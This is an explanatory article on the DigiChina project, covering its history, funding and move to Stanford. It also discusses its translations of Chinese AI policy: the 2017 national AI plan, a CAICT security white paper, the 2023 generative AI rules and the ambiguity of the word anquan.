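# DigiChina: translating China's technology policy, from New America to Stanford

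## What DigiChina is and how it moved to Stanford

DigiChina is a collaborative project that translates Chinese policy documents on digital technology into English and explains them. The translations are free to read. The project covers cybersecurity law, rules on data, artificial intelligence (AI) and China's official push for greater technological independence. It published its first work in July 2017 at New America, a think tank in Washington. Since 2021 it has published from Stanford University, where its full name is the DigiChina Project. Its editor-in-chief is Graham Webster, a former journalist who works on Chinese technology policy and US–China relations.

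DigiChina now gives its aim as understanding Chinese technology policy "through direct engagement with primary sources", meaning laws, plans, speeches and white papers. It promises analysis, context, translation and expert opinion, in that order. Its home page still has the older wording, which says the project works "primarily through translating and analyzing Chinese-language sources". The difference is small, but it fits the project's recent turn towards expert commentary.

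### Public documents, few readers

In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster said that anyone who reads Chinese can find a great deal of public material on what China's government is thinking and planning, although its political system is often opaque. He was disagreeing with a claim he often heard in Washington, that nobody can know what China is doing on technology policy because it is all secret. Most people in English-language policy debates cannot read Chinese, and those who can may not know the specialized legal and bureaucratic vocabulary.

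Webster also said that common phrases in the debate, such as "AI arms race", "cyber authoritarianism" and "decoupling" (the separation of the US and Chinese technology sectors), are useful starting points but tend to presuppose how a huge number of separate developments will turn out. He wanted people of any ideology to be able to use the translations and see how messy the policy is. The translations can only do this up to a point, because a published plan shows what officials want others to know and do, but not the argument that came before it or whether anybody will carry it out.

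The documents come from many offices, and it matters which one issued them. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, passes laws. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues regulations and national plans, and the ministries under it write narrower plans for their own fields. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main internet regulator. ChinaFile's *Meatspace* explains that the CAC has led in this field since 2014, writing and enforcing the rules on what people may put online and regulating cybersecurity, data security and privacy. State think tanks publish white papers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which sits under the industry ministry, is a think tank that comes up often. White papers are not binding, but they can be a fair guide to what officials are considering.

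The Communist Party is involved in all of this. In the Leiden Asia Centre's *China's Cyber Governance Institutions*, the legal scholar Rogier Creemers described a system with Xi Jinping personally at the top and numerous party and state bodies, think tanks, technical organisations, sector associations and industrial alliances below him. Their needs differ and sometimes conflict, so "China has decided" is often a poor summary of a document that one agency wrote for its own purposes.

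Readers also need to know what stage a text has reached. Chinese regulators often publish a draft and invite comments for a fixed period. The draft has no legal force, and the regulator can rewrite or drop it. Companies have to comply with a final rule from the date it takes effect. In April 2023, DigiChina sent its newsletter readers a translation of rules on generative AI that were still open for comment. A company that treated that draft as law would have prepared for the wrong requirements. For China's main privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law, DigiChina compiled a guide linking to its translations and analysis from the whole legislative history, so readers can see how the text changed. Final rules can also be short-lived. The CAC introduced a cumbersome regime for sending data abroad in 2022 and replaced it with a lighter one in March 2024.

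### From an informal group to New America

Creemers had been doing this kind of work alone for years. During his doctoral and postdoctoral research, he built China Copyright and Media, a database of Chinese legal and regulatory documents on media, intellectual property, ideology and technology, and translated most of them himself. By DigiChina's count, more than 800 academic papers have cited the database, and tens of thousands of people still visit it each year. This is decent evidence that scholars wanted such translations before DigiChina existed. The database remains online as an archive but takes no new entries. DigiChina has copied the internet-related documents into its own library, labeling each with its source.

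DigiChina began as an informal collaboration. Webster recalled that several people at different think tanks, consultancies and universities shared an interest in explaining Chinese laws and official language. They then approached New America, which took them in under its Cybersecurity Initiative. Creemers, then a postdoctoral scholar at Leiden University in the Netherlands, co-founded DigiChina and became a China Digital Economy Fellow at New America, according to New America's *Rogier Creemers*. The early group also included Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group; Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military's use of AI; John Costello, who worked on China's cyber forces; and Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese data policy.

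By May 2019 Sacks was leading a branch of the work, the DigiChina Data Governance Project. According to a witness biography (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), the project translated and analyzed material on cross-border data transfer, privacy and security, and their implications for AI, and compared China's data rules with the debates under way in Europe, the United States and the rest of Asia.

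Webster came to the group from Yale. *Graham Webster*, his biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), lists degrees in journalism and East Asian studies, a period in Beijing writing about the Chinese internet for CNET News, and five years at Yale Law School, from 2012 to 2017. At Yale he ran the "Track II" dialogues between the United States and China, in which experts and former officials meet to work on problems that their governments find hard to discuss. He says he was "roped into" the translation project while still there. He coordinated it, first as coordinating editor at New America and later as editor-in-chief.

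The group grew quickly. By June 2018, less than a year after its first publication, it had published translations and analysis by 12 scholars from 10 organisations. By the time of the Stanford interview, more than 40 people had contributed and the project had more than 80 publications. The interview is undated, but Webster spoke of both a second Trump administration and a Biden administration as possible, so it took place before the result of the November 2020 election was known. He listed professors, think-tank scholars, students, people early in their careers, and experienced analysts from government and industry among the contributors. Most of them gave their time while working for other employers.

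### Who paid

DigiChina received its first large grant in June 2018, $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint fund and research effort of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. In *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy*, the initiative's executive director, Tim Hwang, wrote that the news and policy circles were full of speculation about Chinese AI policy, but international discussion often took place "in a vacuum". He argued that a productive conversation needed access to what the Chinese government and others had published. DigiChina was providing that access with volunteer translators, and the money would go towards a much larger archive.

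In New America's announcement, which DigiChina now keeps on its own site, the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, argued that Americans had to understand Chinese policy because other countries would create some of the new technology, and that the language barrier and the peculiarities of China's system made this difficult. The Initiative was largely funding what the group might do next, since New America still had little AI work to cite: a full translation of the 2017 national AI plan, a translation of a government plan for AI through 2020, and excerpts from a white paper on technical standards.

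A second grant followed in July 2020, when the Ford Foundation approved $350,000 for two years, to June 2022, as core support for the translation, collection and distribution of Chinese policy research. Core support pays for a project's running costs as well as particular publications. Webster said the grant would "keep the lights on", and that hiring more editorial and research staff would depend on raising more money.

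It is less clear who has funded the project since June 2022. DigiChina still says its major funding comes from Ford. In November 2024 the Ford Foundation approved another $485,000 for Stanford, this time as core support for CISAC, to better inform policymakers about China's advanced technology and its global effects. The grant covered September 2024 to August 2026. Ford does not mention DigiChina in its entry for the grant, but the subject matches and Webster works at CISAC, so at least some of the money probably reached the project.

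DigiChina started early but is no longer the only project of its kind. The Ford Foundation also funds Interpret: China, a platform at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, where staff translate and analyse Chinese primary sources for English speakers. Ford describes much the same purpose for that grant, which gave the platform $600,000 between 2022 and 2025. That is $200,000 a year, compared with $175,000 a year for DigiChina under the 2020 grant.

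### The move, in order

Accounts of the move give different years, mainly because the people, the money and the publications changed address at different times.

On 6 June 2019, New America and Stanford announced that DigiChina would become a joint effort (New America, 2019). Stanford's side of the partnership was the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG), which opened the same day. GTG was one of the main parts of the new Stanford Cyber Policy Center, itself part of the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, the university's umbrella institute for research on world affairs. GTG director Andrew Grotto and Webster presented the partnership at the center's launch (DigiChina, *Cyber Policy Center Launch*).

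Ian Wallace, who directed New America's Cybersecurity Initiative, said the think tank was proud of the project's first two years but had recognised that "in order to achieve its potential we needed a university partner". He did not explain what a university would add, but Webster later called Stanford a powerhouse in Chinese studies and a centre of global digital development. Money may also have been a factor in the move, though neither institution has said so.

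The Leiden Asia Centre, a research centre at Creemers's university in the Netherlands, was a DigiChina partner both before and after the Stanford agreement. Its staff and student researchers contributed to the publications, while editing and coordination stayed in the United States. Creemers also ran a parallel project at the centre on China and global cybersecurity from 2019 to 2023, funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, according to the Leiden Asia Centre's *Rogier Creemers*.

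For nearly two years after June 2019, DigiChina was based at both Stanford and New America. *Graham Webster*, an author biography from that period on the law and security site Lawfare, calls it the "Stanford-New America DigiChina project" and lists Webster as its editor-in-chief and a New America fellow. The 2020 Ford grant was for the DigiChina Project at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, so Stanford had funding for the project while new work was still appearing on New America's site.

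DigiChina began publishing all its new work at Stanford in March 2021. In October 2021 it republished its whole archive there, back to 2017. On October 11, New America (2021) posted a notice directing readers to the new site and said that any updates or revisions would go into the Stanford version. This matters for anyone citing the early translations, because many exist in two copies and the editors correct only the one at Stanford.

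CISAC's biography of Webster describes him as "bringing DigiChina to Stanford in 2019". The partnership and Webster's own move date from that year, but 2021 is the better date for the change in where DigiChina was published.

### Where it sits now

Stanford has since reorganized the units around the project. The Cyber Policy Center became a joint initiative of the Freeman Spogli Institute and Stanford Law School, and an undated law school announcement still listed GTG among the center's six programs. According to its old website, the center ran from June 2019 to September 2025, and its work continues, with a broader scope, as the Tech Impact and Policy Center.

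The Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance (GTG) did not become part of the renamed center. Its home page is now on CISAC's site, and its leaders are Grotto and Colin Kahl, who also directs the Freeman Spogli Institute. CISAC's *Information Technology*, in a report on a May 2026 panel, lists Grotto as a research scholar at CISAC and director of GTG, and Jeff Hancock as director of the Tech Impact and Policy Center. Webster's current biography also places DigiChina at CISAC. Some older pages still place the project at the Cyber Policy Center, including the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Graham Webster* and DigiChina's own site, in the address at the foot of the page.

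Stanford does not appear to have published any account of when or why GTG changed centers. The closure in September 2025 is the obvious explanation, but Ford's second grant went to CISAC for work that began in September 2024. If that grant paid for DigiChina, the connection with CISAC is at least a year older than the closure. Either way, the change was modest, since CISAC belongs to the same institute as the Cyber Policy Center did, and the project has kept its program and editor.

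### The plans of 2020 and the site today

In the 2020 interview, Webster said the project was building an online database where researchers could read primary sources in both the original Chinese and English. He also wanted a knowledge base of background entries on important institutions, legal concepts and phrases, so that non-specialists could see Chinese legal language in context. With more money, the project might also have in-house editors and researchers.

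The planned library now exists, and visitors to DigiChina can sort its work by date, separate translations from analysis, and pick out topics such as semiconductors, algorithms, personal information, the digital currency e-CNY or "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining civilian and defence technology. They can also pull up everything that came from New America or from Creemers's old database. The search page has no filter for Chinese texts, and nothing else on it indicates that the bilingual part of the plan was carried out across the whole library.

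The knowledge base partly fulfilled the original idea. It has its own filter, and the guide to the Personal Information Protection Law is described there as a "knowledge base entry". That guide is mainly a list of links to DigiChina's translations and articles, which is more useful to someone who already knows what the law is than to the broader audience Webster had in mind. The project's lexicon pieces come closer to the original idea. One of them examines how people in China talk about "agentic AI", meaning systems that act on a user's behalf rather than only answer questions.

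DigiChina had no lasting growth in staff. In early 2023, Webster wrote the newsletter with a student editor, Tianyu Fang. By April 2026, the *People* page listed two people, Webster and editor-at-large Johanna Costigan. The page still had a filter for student editors, but nobody was listed under it.

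## The 2017 translation of China's national AI plan

China's State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (AIDP) on 20 July 2017. The plan sets national goals for AI up to 2030 and covers research, industry, schools, courts, the military and the law. DigiChina published the whole text in English on 1 August. It was one of the project's first major translations and is still its best known.

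### Making and correcting the text

Creemers, Webster, Triolo and Kania translated the plan. In the introduction to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), they thanked Costello for comments that improved it and gave an email address for readers' comments. The vocabulary changes from part to part, probably because they divided the document between them. They used "swarm", "mass", "collective", "crowd" and "group" intelligence for what looks like a single concept, intelligence that emerges when many people or machines work together. The main passage on that technology concerns the internet, mass collaboration and the open sharing of knowledge, although "swarm intelligence" may make English readers think of drones.

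The translation first came out as a PDF called "A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan". In October 2018 Webster changed "Next" to "New" in the title, to match DigiChina's other writing on the subject, and added a note explaining the change. "New generation" also better describes AI that already exists.

He changed nothing else except an email address, so the small errors from 2017 remain. "Depth learning" should be "deep learning". "Deep intensive learning" is almost certainly deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "military deduction" probably means war-gaming. None of these errors affects the plan's goals. Readers who don't know Communist Party language have a bigger problem, since the translators didn't explain slogans such as the "five in one" overall layout. Their only footnote is about an older state program for chips and software.

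### What the plan contains

The State Council began by assessing where China stood. It ranked the country second in the world for AI papers and patents and called it a leader in voice and visual recognition. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. It then set goals for three dates.

| Year | General goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and ethics |
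|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
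| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, norms and policies |

The plan also called for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, the phrase that foreign readers noticed most. The yuan figures are targets for the size of the industry, and the core industry would have to grow by about 20 percent a year throughout the 2020s to reach them. The State Council gave no total for public spending, but it told officials to make full use of existing funds and to draw in private capital.

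Most of the document lists work to do. It covers eight areas of basic theory and eight of key technology, from natural language processing to brain-inspired chips, followed by uses in factories, farms, hospitals, elder care and courts. The police were to get better video analysis and biometric identification. The drafters also hoped AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help keep society stable. One of the six main tasks is to move AI between civilian and military users, including for command and decision-making.

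The plan discussed risk at some length for a document about growth. It warned that AI could change employment, violate privacy and challenge international norms. It called for research on civil and criminal responsibility in cases involving AI, a way to trace decisions and hold people accountable, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. It also called for early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. Officials were to monitor the effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, supervise both the design and use of algorithms, and get tougher on the abuse of personal data.

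These passages are mostly instructions to begin work. The legal section's heading calls for laws and norms "that promote the development of AI", so the drafters meant regulation to help the industry as well as restrain it. They did not explain how protecting privacy would fit with monitoring the public's psychology.

### Three readings by the translators

*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) came out on the same day as the translation and contains three separate analyses of the plan, which do not entirely agree.

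Creemers saw the plan as a legacy of central planning. He explained that Chinese policymakers start from a "dominant contradiction", the main tension of a historical period, and derive from it layers of smaller problems to solve. In 2017 the leadership saw that tension as being between high material needs and lagging productivity. Creemers compared the plan to a child's list for Santa, with little about how to achieve its goals except spending money. It was "not a moonshot", he said, because the Moon landing had one simple goal. He thought some phrases were included only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy.

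He warned against dismissing the plan as just paperwork, since officials had spent real political capital on it, and against seeing it as "a Chinese ploy for world domination". Foreign observers had emphasized the military uses, but he thought Chinese officials were mainly concerned with problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare in an aging country.

Triolo and Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had driven the plan, since the plan linked AI to almost every other major science program. Private companies had the data and could pay for the best people, so Triolo and Webster expected China to be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, though perhaps not because of any government plan. They also doubted that one country could lead in AI generally. For example, a company with unmatched Chinese language technology could not necessarily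 sell the same service in other languages.

They called the plan's attention to regulation and ethics "uncommonly foresighted". That judgment has held up fairly well. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, dates the government's stated intentions on AI ethics and governance to this plan.

Kania put more weight on international rivalry. She wrote that China might surpass the United States and lead the world in AI through "indigenous innovation", meaning developing core technology at home. In the meantime, the government was encouraging companies to buy foreign firms and open laboratories abroad, and was recruiting scientists through schemes such as the "Thousand Talents" plan. She expected the foreign purchases to cause friction, and Chinese investment in Silicon Valley startups had already started a debate in the United States about reviewing such deals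 more strictly. She also expected the military to use civilian advances, though she said this might not be straightforward.

The plan's text supports Creemers on "world domination". The State Council wanted China to lead, and even to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology", but it also called for open-source sharing, joint research centers and cooperation on international rules. Creemers's claim about domestic priorities is weaker, and Kania's reading is closer to the text. The plan's first paragraph refers to building a "first-mover advantage", and the section on international competition comes before those on the economy and public services.

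Creemers's complaint about method also has some basis. Kania wrote of "significant funding", and Triolo and Webster of "a high level of government investment", but the plan gives no figure to support either phrase.

By 2018, the government had begun to carry out the AIDP. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, an essay for DigiChina, described a new office for this purpose under the Ministry of Science and Technology, with 15 other agencies taking part. Three military organizations had seats in the office. An advisory committee had 27 members, only five of them from companies. Local governments were writing their own plans, and a development zone in Wuhan had set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year. Triolo and Goodrich still thought the government was taking advantage of a boom that private companies had started, and they noted that earlier national drives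 on big data and the "internet of things" seemed to have petered out.

### Was it the first?

When New America announced its AI grant in June 2018, it said that DigiChina had published "the first complete English-language translation" of the plan. This may be true, but Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo also translated the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) for the Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA), and it is unclear which translation came first. The FLIA version gives the date of the State Council's notice, 8 July 2017, but not its own publication date. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of AI policies in several countries, dates the FLIA translation only to 2017. To be first, FLIA would have had to finish within twelve days of the plan's release, which is possible, since DigiChina's four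 translators did so.

The two versions translate the most quoted phrase differently. DigiChina has China becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, while FLIA has "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world". The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao* (主要), can mean "main" or "major", and because Chinese has no articles, "a major center" is also possible. "Primary" is reasonable, but the strongest of these options. Kania's own analysis uses "premier".

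DigiChina's English is generally better. FLIA translated the party's two centenary goals, which refer to the hundredth anniversaries of the party and the People's Republic, as "two hundred years" goals. It also used "subversive" for breakthroughs that DigiChina called "disruptive". FLIA did better with "five in one", which it spelled out as economic, political, cultural, social and ecological progress. DigiChina translated one 2025 goal as AI "security assessment", while FLIA used "safety assessment", because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

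### Who used it

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Department of the Air Force, republished the full translation as a PDF in *In Their Own Words*, its series of Chinese texts in English, and thanked DigiChina. The introduction still uses the old "Next Generation" title. Elsewhere in the series, the institute calls DigiChina "of great use to the China research community" and the AIDP "of particular interest" to its readers. An Air Force Reserve cyber unit has the same notice on its website.

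A computer science course site at Florida State University also carried the uncorrected PDF, New America's *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. DigiChina returned to the plan in October 2019 with *AI Policy and China*, a special report by 14 specialists. Its introduction looks back at the translation and the three analyses. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which also translates Chinese documents, posted the report's announcement, which mentions the AIDP translation, on its site.

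Webster (2018), one of the translators, cited the 2017 analysis in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. The congressional commission's hearing on 8 June was about how the United States should respond to Chinese market distortions. Webster called the AIDP "full of aspirations" and said its drafters knew that changes in technology or markets might alter what counted as success. He advised people to spend more time on concrete events than on plans. He said big numbers could mislead because high-technology targets set more than a few years ahead were unlikely to rest on a realistic assessment. He also warned that if the plan became a symbol, foreign pressure to drop it would probably harden Chinese resolve.

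Webster's testimony gave the commission a careful reading of the plan. It is weak evidence of independent demand for the translation, since he was citing his own project and most of his testimony was about cybersecurity and data rules.

Researchers have used the translation for varied purposes. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes it several times in a discussion of semiconductors and international politics. *AI Family Integration Index (AFII)* (2025), which is about how ready countries are for AI in family life, lists it among its national AI strategies and links to the old New America copy.

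Other cases are harder to trace. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of AI, uses the title "A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", as the original PDF did. However, We Count's *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, a catalog entry at a Canadian research center, is for an item from the *China Science and Technology Newsletter* with almost the same title. The word "Next" therefore doesn't prove that an author used DigiChina's version.

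Even a clear citation shows only that a researcher relied on this translation, or at least had it to hand, not that the researcher would have reached a different conclusion without it. The 2019 survey of AI policies cited DigiChina's translation of a different Chinese document but listed FLIA's version of the AIDP. It summarized China's ambition as becoming "the global AI leader in 2030". *Computational Power*, which used DigiChina's translation, describes China as aiming to be the world's "primary" leader in the technology. The two translations led to nearly the same summary, and both summaries turned the plan's goal of becoming a center of innovation into leadership of the whole field.

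### Over-reading the plan

Other summaries got the dates wrong. *Potential impact of artificial intelligence on the emerging world order* says that China aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2025, but the plan expected only some technologies and applications to reach that level by then. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* says that China planned to lead the world by 2025 in fields such as drones and voice and image recognition. The State Council wanted leading companies in those fields but set no date for them.

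The evidence for Washington is less direct. Hwang complained about speculation in policy circles ten months after the translation appeared, but he was explaining the grant to DigiChina at the time. Triolo and Goodrich wrote that the AIDP had led to "numerous unfounded reports" that China had already surpassed the United States or was leading in AI globally. They blamed media and analysts in general, and neither they nor Hwang named an official who had misread the plan.

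Even someone who knew the text well could make this exaggeration. Triolo had helped translate the AIDP, but in a table of Chinese policy documents in the same essay, he and Goodrich described it as a roadmap for China "to dominate AI sector globally by 2030".

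## Translating Chinese texts on AI safety and AI law, 2019 to 2023

One of the AIDP's goals for 2025 was the ability to assess and control AI *anquan* (安全), meaning safety or security. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, set out its view of what the subject covered in a 2018 white paper. DigiChina published English excerpts on 21 February 2019 as *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*.

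### The CAICT white paper

CAICT divided the subject into three dimensions: risks, applications and management. Risks are the harm AI could do. Applications are uses of AI to protect something else, such as a computer network. Management means the laws, standards, tests and trained staff that would limit the risks and encourage the applications.

The white paper has six kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | What CAICT put under it |
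|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Vulnerabilities and backdoors in networks and learning frameworks, malicious use of AI |
| Data security | Biased training data, tampering, leaks of private data |
| Algorithmic security | Defects in models, decisions that nobody can explain |
| Information security | AI in the spread of information, and the content that smart products carry |
| Societal security | Structural unemployment, ethical harm, danger to people's physical safety |
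| National security | Military uses of AI, and threats to the political system through public opinion |

It also lists six applications. Four would be familiar to a foreign security company: network protection, data management, smart security systems and financial risk control. The other two are information censorship and public opinion monitoring. CAICT therefore treated the use of AI to monitor public opinion as a benefit, even though it considered AI's influence on public opinion a danger.

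The recommendations are just as mixed. CAICT wanted a personal information law that drew on the European Union's data protection regulation, clearer liability for accidents, and independent testing of AI products. It wanted China to overcome the "stranglehold" in basic technologies while bringing in technology from abroad. It said universities should cut places on courses for jobs that AI could replace, and officials should guide public opinion after accidents with immature products such as self-driving cars, to reduce "social anxiety". CAICT also called for AI to be more consistent with human values and for countries to avoid an AI arms race, but it did not say how to achieve either.

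### Eight responses

Eight specialists commented on the paper in *Chinese Thinking on AI Security in Comparative Context*, DigiChina's first online symposium. They disagreed mainly over how much common ground the paper offered.

Kania thought CAICT's work on the risks was rigorous, but she stressed its ideological side. CAICT counted the security of the political system as part of national security, and "harmful network content" has a broad meaning in China. She expected the government to see even unemployment as a threat to the regime. She hoped Americans and Chinese could work together on AI safety, but thought they should admit from the start that their priorities and concepts might differ. She noticed that CAICT discussed American and Russian efforts in a new arms race but left out the Chinese military's own efforts.

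Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity fellow at New America, was more worried about an argument he kept hearing in democratic countries, that Chinese society doesn't care about technology ethics, so democracies only slow themselves down by trying to make AI safe. He said the CAICT paper showed that this picture of China was "inaccurate and overly sweeping". The paper discussed biased training data and defective models, which people in democracies also discussed, and he thought shared standards might help everyone. He also warned that Beijing could use standards to promote censorship.

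Sherman and Kania disagree less than they appear to. Sherman was answering a claim that China had no regard at all for AI ethics. One serious Chinese paper is enough to disprove that claim, but it does not show that any ministry or company behaved differently. The text gives more support to Kania's point about priorities, since two of the six applications are tools of political control.

Maarten Van Horenbeeck, another New America fellow, thought the most interesting thing about the framework was its omission of privacy and individual rights. He was right about the framework, which mentions privacy only in connection with leaks. The recommendations are better on this point, since they call for limits on the excessive use of personal information. A Chinese privacy law also took effect in 2021.

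Triolo and Charlotte Stix, a researcher at Cambridge, noted that several Chinese agencies were competing for a leading role in AI governance and that no regulator was clearly in charge of it. They read the white paper as partly CAICT's bid for a role, and its views as not necessarily the government's.

### Safety or security?

Sherman wrote about "safe and ethical AI", although DigiChina's translators had used "security" almost throughout the excerpts. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In English, safety usually means that a system does not cause accidental harm, while security means protection against an attacker or a threat to the state.

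The ambiguity of *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security", is easiest to see in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), because the page has the Chinese text below the English. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, arranged the translation of this scholars' proposal for a Chinese AI law. Under the first article, the law is meant to safeguard national "sovereignty, development, and security" (国家主权、发展和安全利益) and to promote "the safe development of AI" (人工智能安全发展). English readers see a national security aim followed by an AI safety aim, but the Chinese uses *anquan* in both phrases, and the second could also mean "secure development".

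The phrase *anquan pinggu* (安全评估) causes a more practical difficulty. Under Article 26, a company applying for a permit must submit an "AI security assessment report", and under Article 39, developers must carry out "safety/security evaluations". Both articles use the same Chinese phrase, so they probably refer to the same kind of assessment, but someone reading only the English could easily think that one was about hackers or state security and the other about a wider set of harms. The "security review" (安全审查, *anquan shencha*) in Article 52 is a different process. It applies to work that may affect national security, and its decisions are final.

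Concordia AI's translators explained in a note that they used "security" where they thought the text was about cybersecurity, data or social stability, "safety" where it was closer to what the international scientific community means by AI safety, and "safety/security" where it seemed to be about both. This is sensible, but it means some distinctions in the English are the translators' own.

Comparing two translators' work can be even more misleading. The draft and final versions of China's 2023 rules on generative AI both encourage the use of software and data that are *anquan kexin* (安全可信). DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) translates this as "secure and reliable". The final rules in the AGORA database, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), use a translation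 by the website China Law Translate, which has "safe and reliable". "Secure" suggests protection from hackers or untrustworthy suppliers, whereas "safe" suggests software that does not harm its users. A researcher comparing the translations could wrongly conclude that the regulator had moved from security to safety between April and July.

Other translators have handled the word differently. CSET, the Georgetown center, said in a note to its translation of a 2019 white paper on AI standards that it used "security" wherever the right choice was debatable. (Another note in the same translation refers readers to DigiChina's version of the AIDP.) This default makes a text consistent, but it can hide passages about accidents. CSET has not always kept to it. It translated the title of a draft standard for training data as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial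 Intelligence Pre-Training*, and explained that the rules cover censorship of criticism of the Communist Party as well as people's physical safety. China's market regulator, SAMR, chose "security" for the English title of the final version, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses both "safety" and "security" in his newsletter, ChinAI, as in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. This is clumsy but suits the CAICT report, which covers attacks on language models as well as "value alignment lapses", where a model's behavior departs from human values. Seven years earlier, Ding had translated part of another white paper for DigiChina under the heading "Safety, Ethics, and Privacy Issues". DigiChina does not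 seem to have had a fixed rule. Printing the Chinese under the English, as it did in 2023, is probably the best solution, at least for readers who can look up a Chinese word.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The CAC, China's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, as Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own versions of ChatGPT. DigiChina released a full translation the next day. Seaton Huang, Helen Toner, Zac Haluza and Creemers translated the draft and Webster edited the translation, after consulting China Law Translate's version. A week later, ten people analyzed the draft in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* (2023).

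Speed was useful here because a foreign company that wanted to comment on the draft had to do so by 10 May. The CAC approved a revised text on 23 May, according to the official notice published with the final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023, in Chinese). It issued the rules jointly with six other agencies on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August.

The final text was quite different. Article 7, on training data, changed as follows:

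| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Providers are responsible for the legality of their data sources | Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources |
| Intellectual property | The data may not contain infringing content | Providers may not infringe other people's rights |
| Personal information | Consent, or another basis in law | Essentially the same |
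| Quality | Providers must be able to ensure that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |

The last row shows the largest change. Nobody who trains a model on text from across the internet can guarantee that all of it is true, but under the final rules, a company can cite its filtering and other efforts to improve the data.

Toner, who worked at CSET and was also on OpenAI's board, had found the April wording especially striking. She thought it might push Chinese teams to develop better filters, but that they would most likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors. This was a fair reading of the draft, but the CAC had removed much of the basis for it by July, so quoting her forecast as a comment on the rules in force misuses it.

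She also asked why the draft covered research and development when nearly all its duties fell on companies providing products and services. The final rules settled this by exempting organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Her third question was whether companies that let others build on their models through a programming interface would remain responsible for everything the models produced, as in the draft. They largely did, since the final rules still count them as providers and hold providers responsible for content.

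The CAC also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, a requirement to check users' real identities, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, although companies still face penalties under other laws. The final rules require a security assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, whereas the draft had required one for every service offered to the public.

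The comments on how the CAC works have held up better than those on particular clauses. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explained why the regulator needed new rules only months after its rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, took effect. The earlier rules covered text, but the CAC had written them mainly with fake video and audio in mind. Sheehan called this a "whack-a-mole" problem. But he thought the CAC could write rules quickly because it kept reusing the same tools, such as a registry where companies file details of their algorithms. The final text still includes the registry.

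Triolo pointed out that censors could not rely on blocking keywords when a chatbot writes a new answer each time. He expected regulators to push companies towards "political alignment", by controlling training data and using human feedback to steer models away from sensitive answers.

The title of DigiChina's page includes the word "draft" and the month, but the page does not appear to include a notice that the CAC has since replaced the text. When Webster mentioned the revised rules that August, he linked to China Law Translate. The Australian National University's repository added a record of DigiChina's translation on 2 July, eight days before the final rules came out, and correctly labels it a draft. The record shows that researchers thought the translation worth keeping, but it does not show how they used it.

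### The scholars' AI law

By August 2023, China's State Council had announced that it would work towards a general AI law. That month a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, released a proposal for one. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's office for internet and information law research, led the team. DigiChina published a translation and, on 23 August, the forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), with an introduction by Webster and comments by five others.

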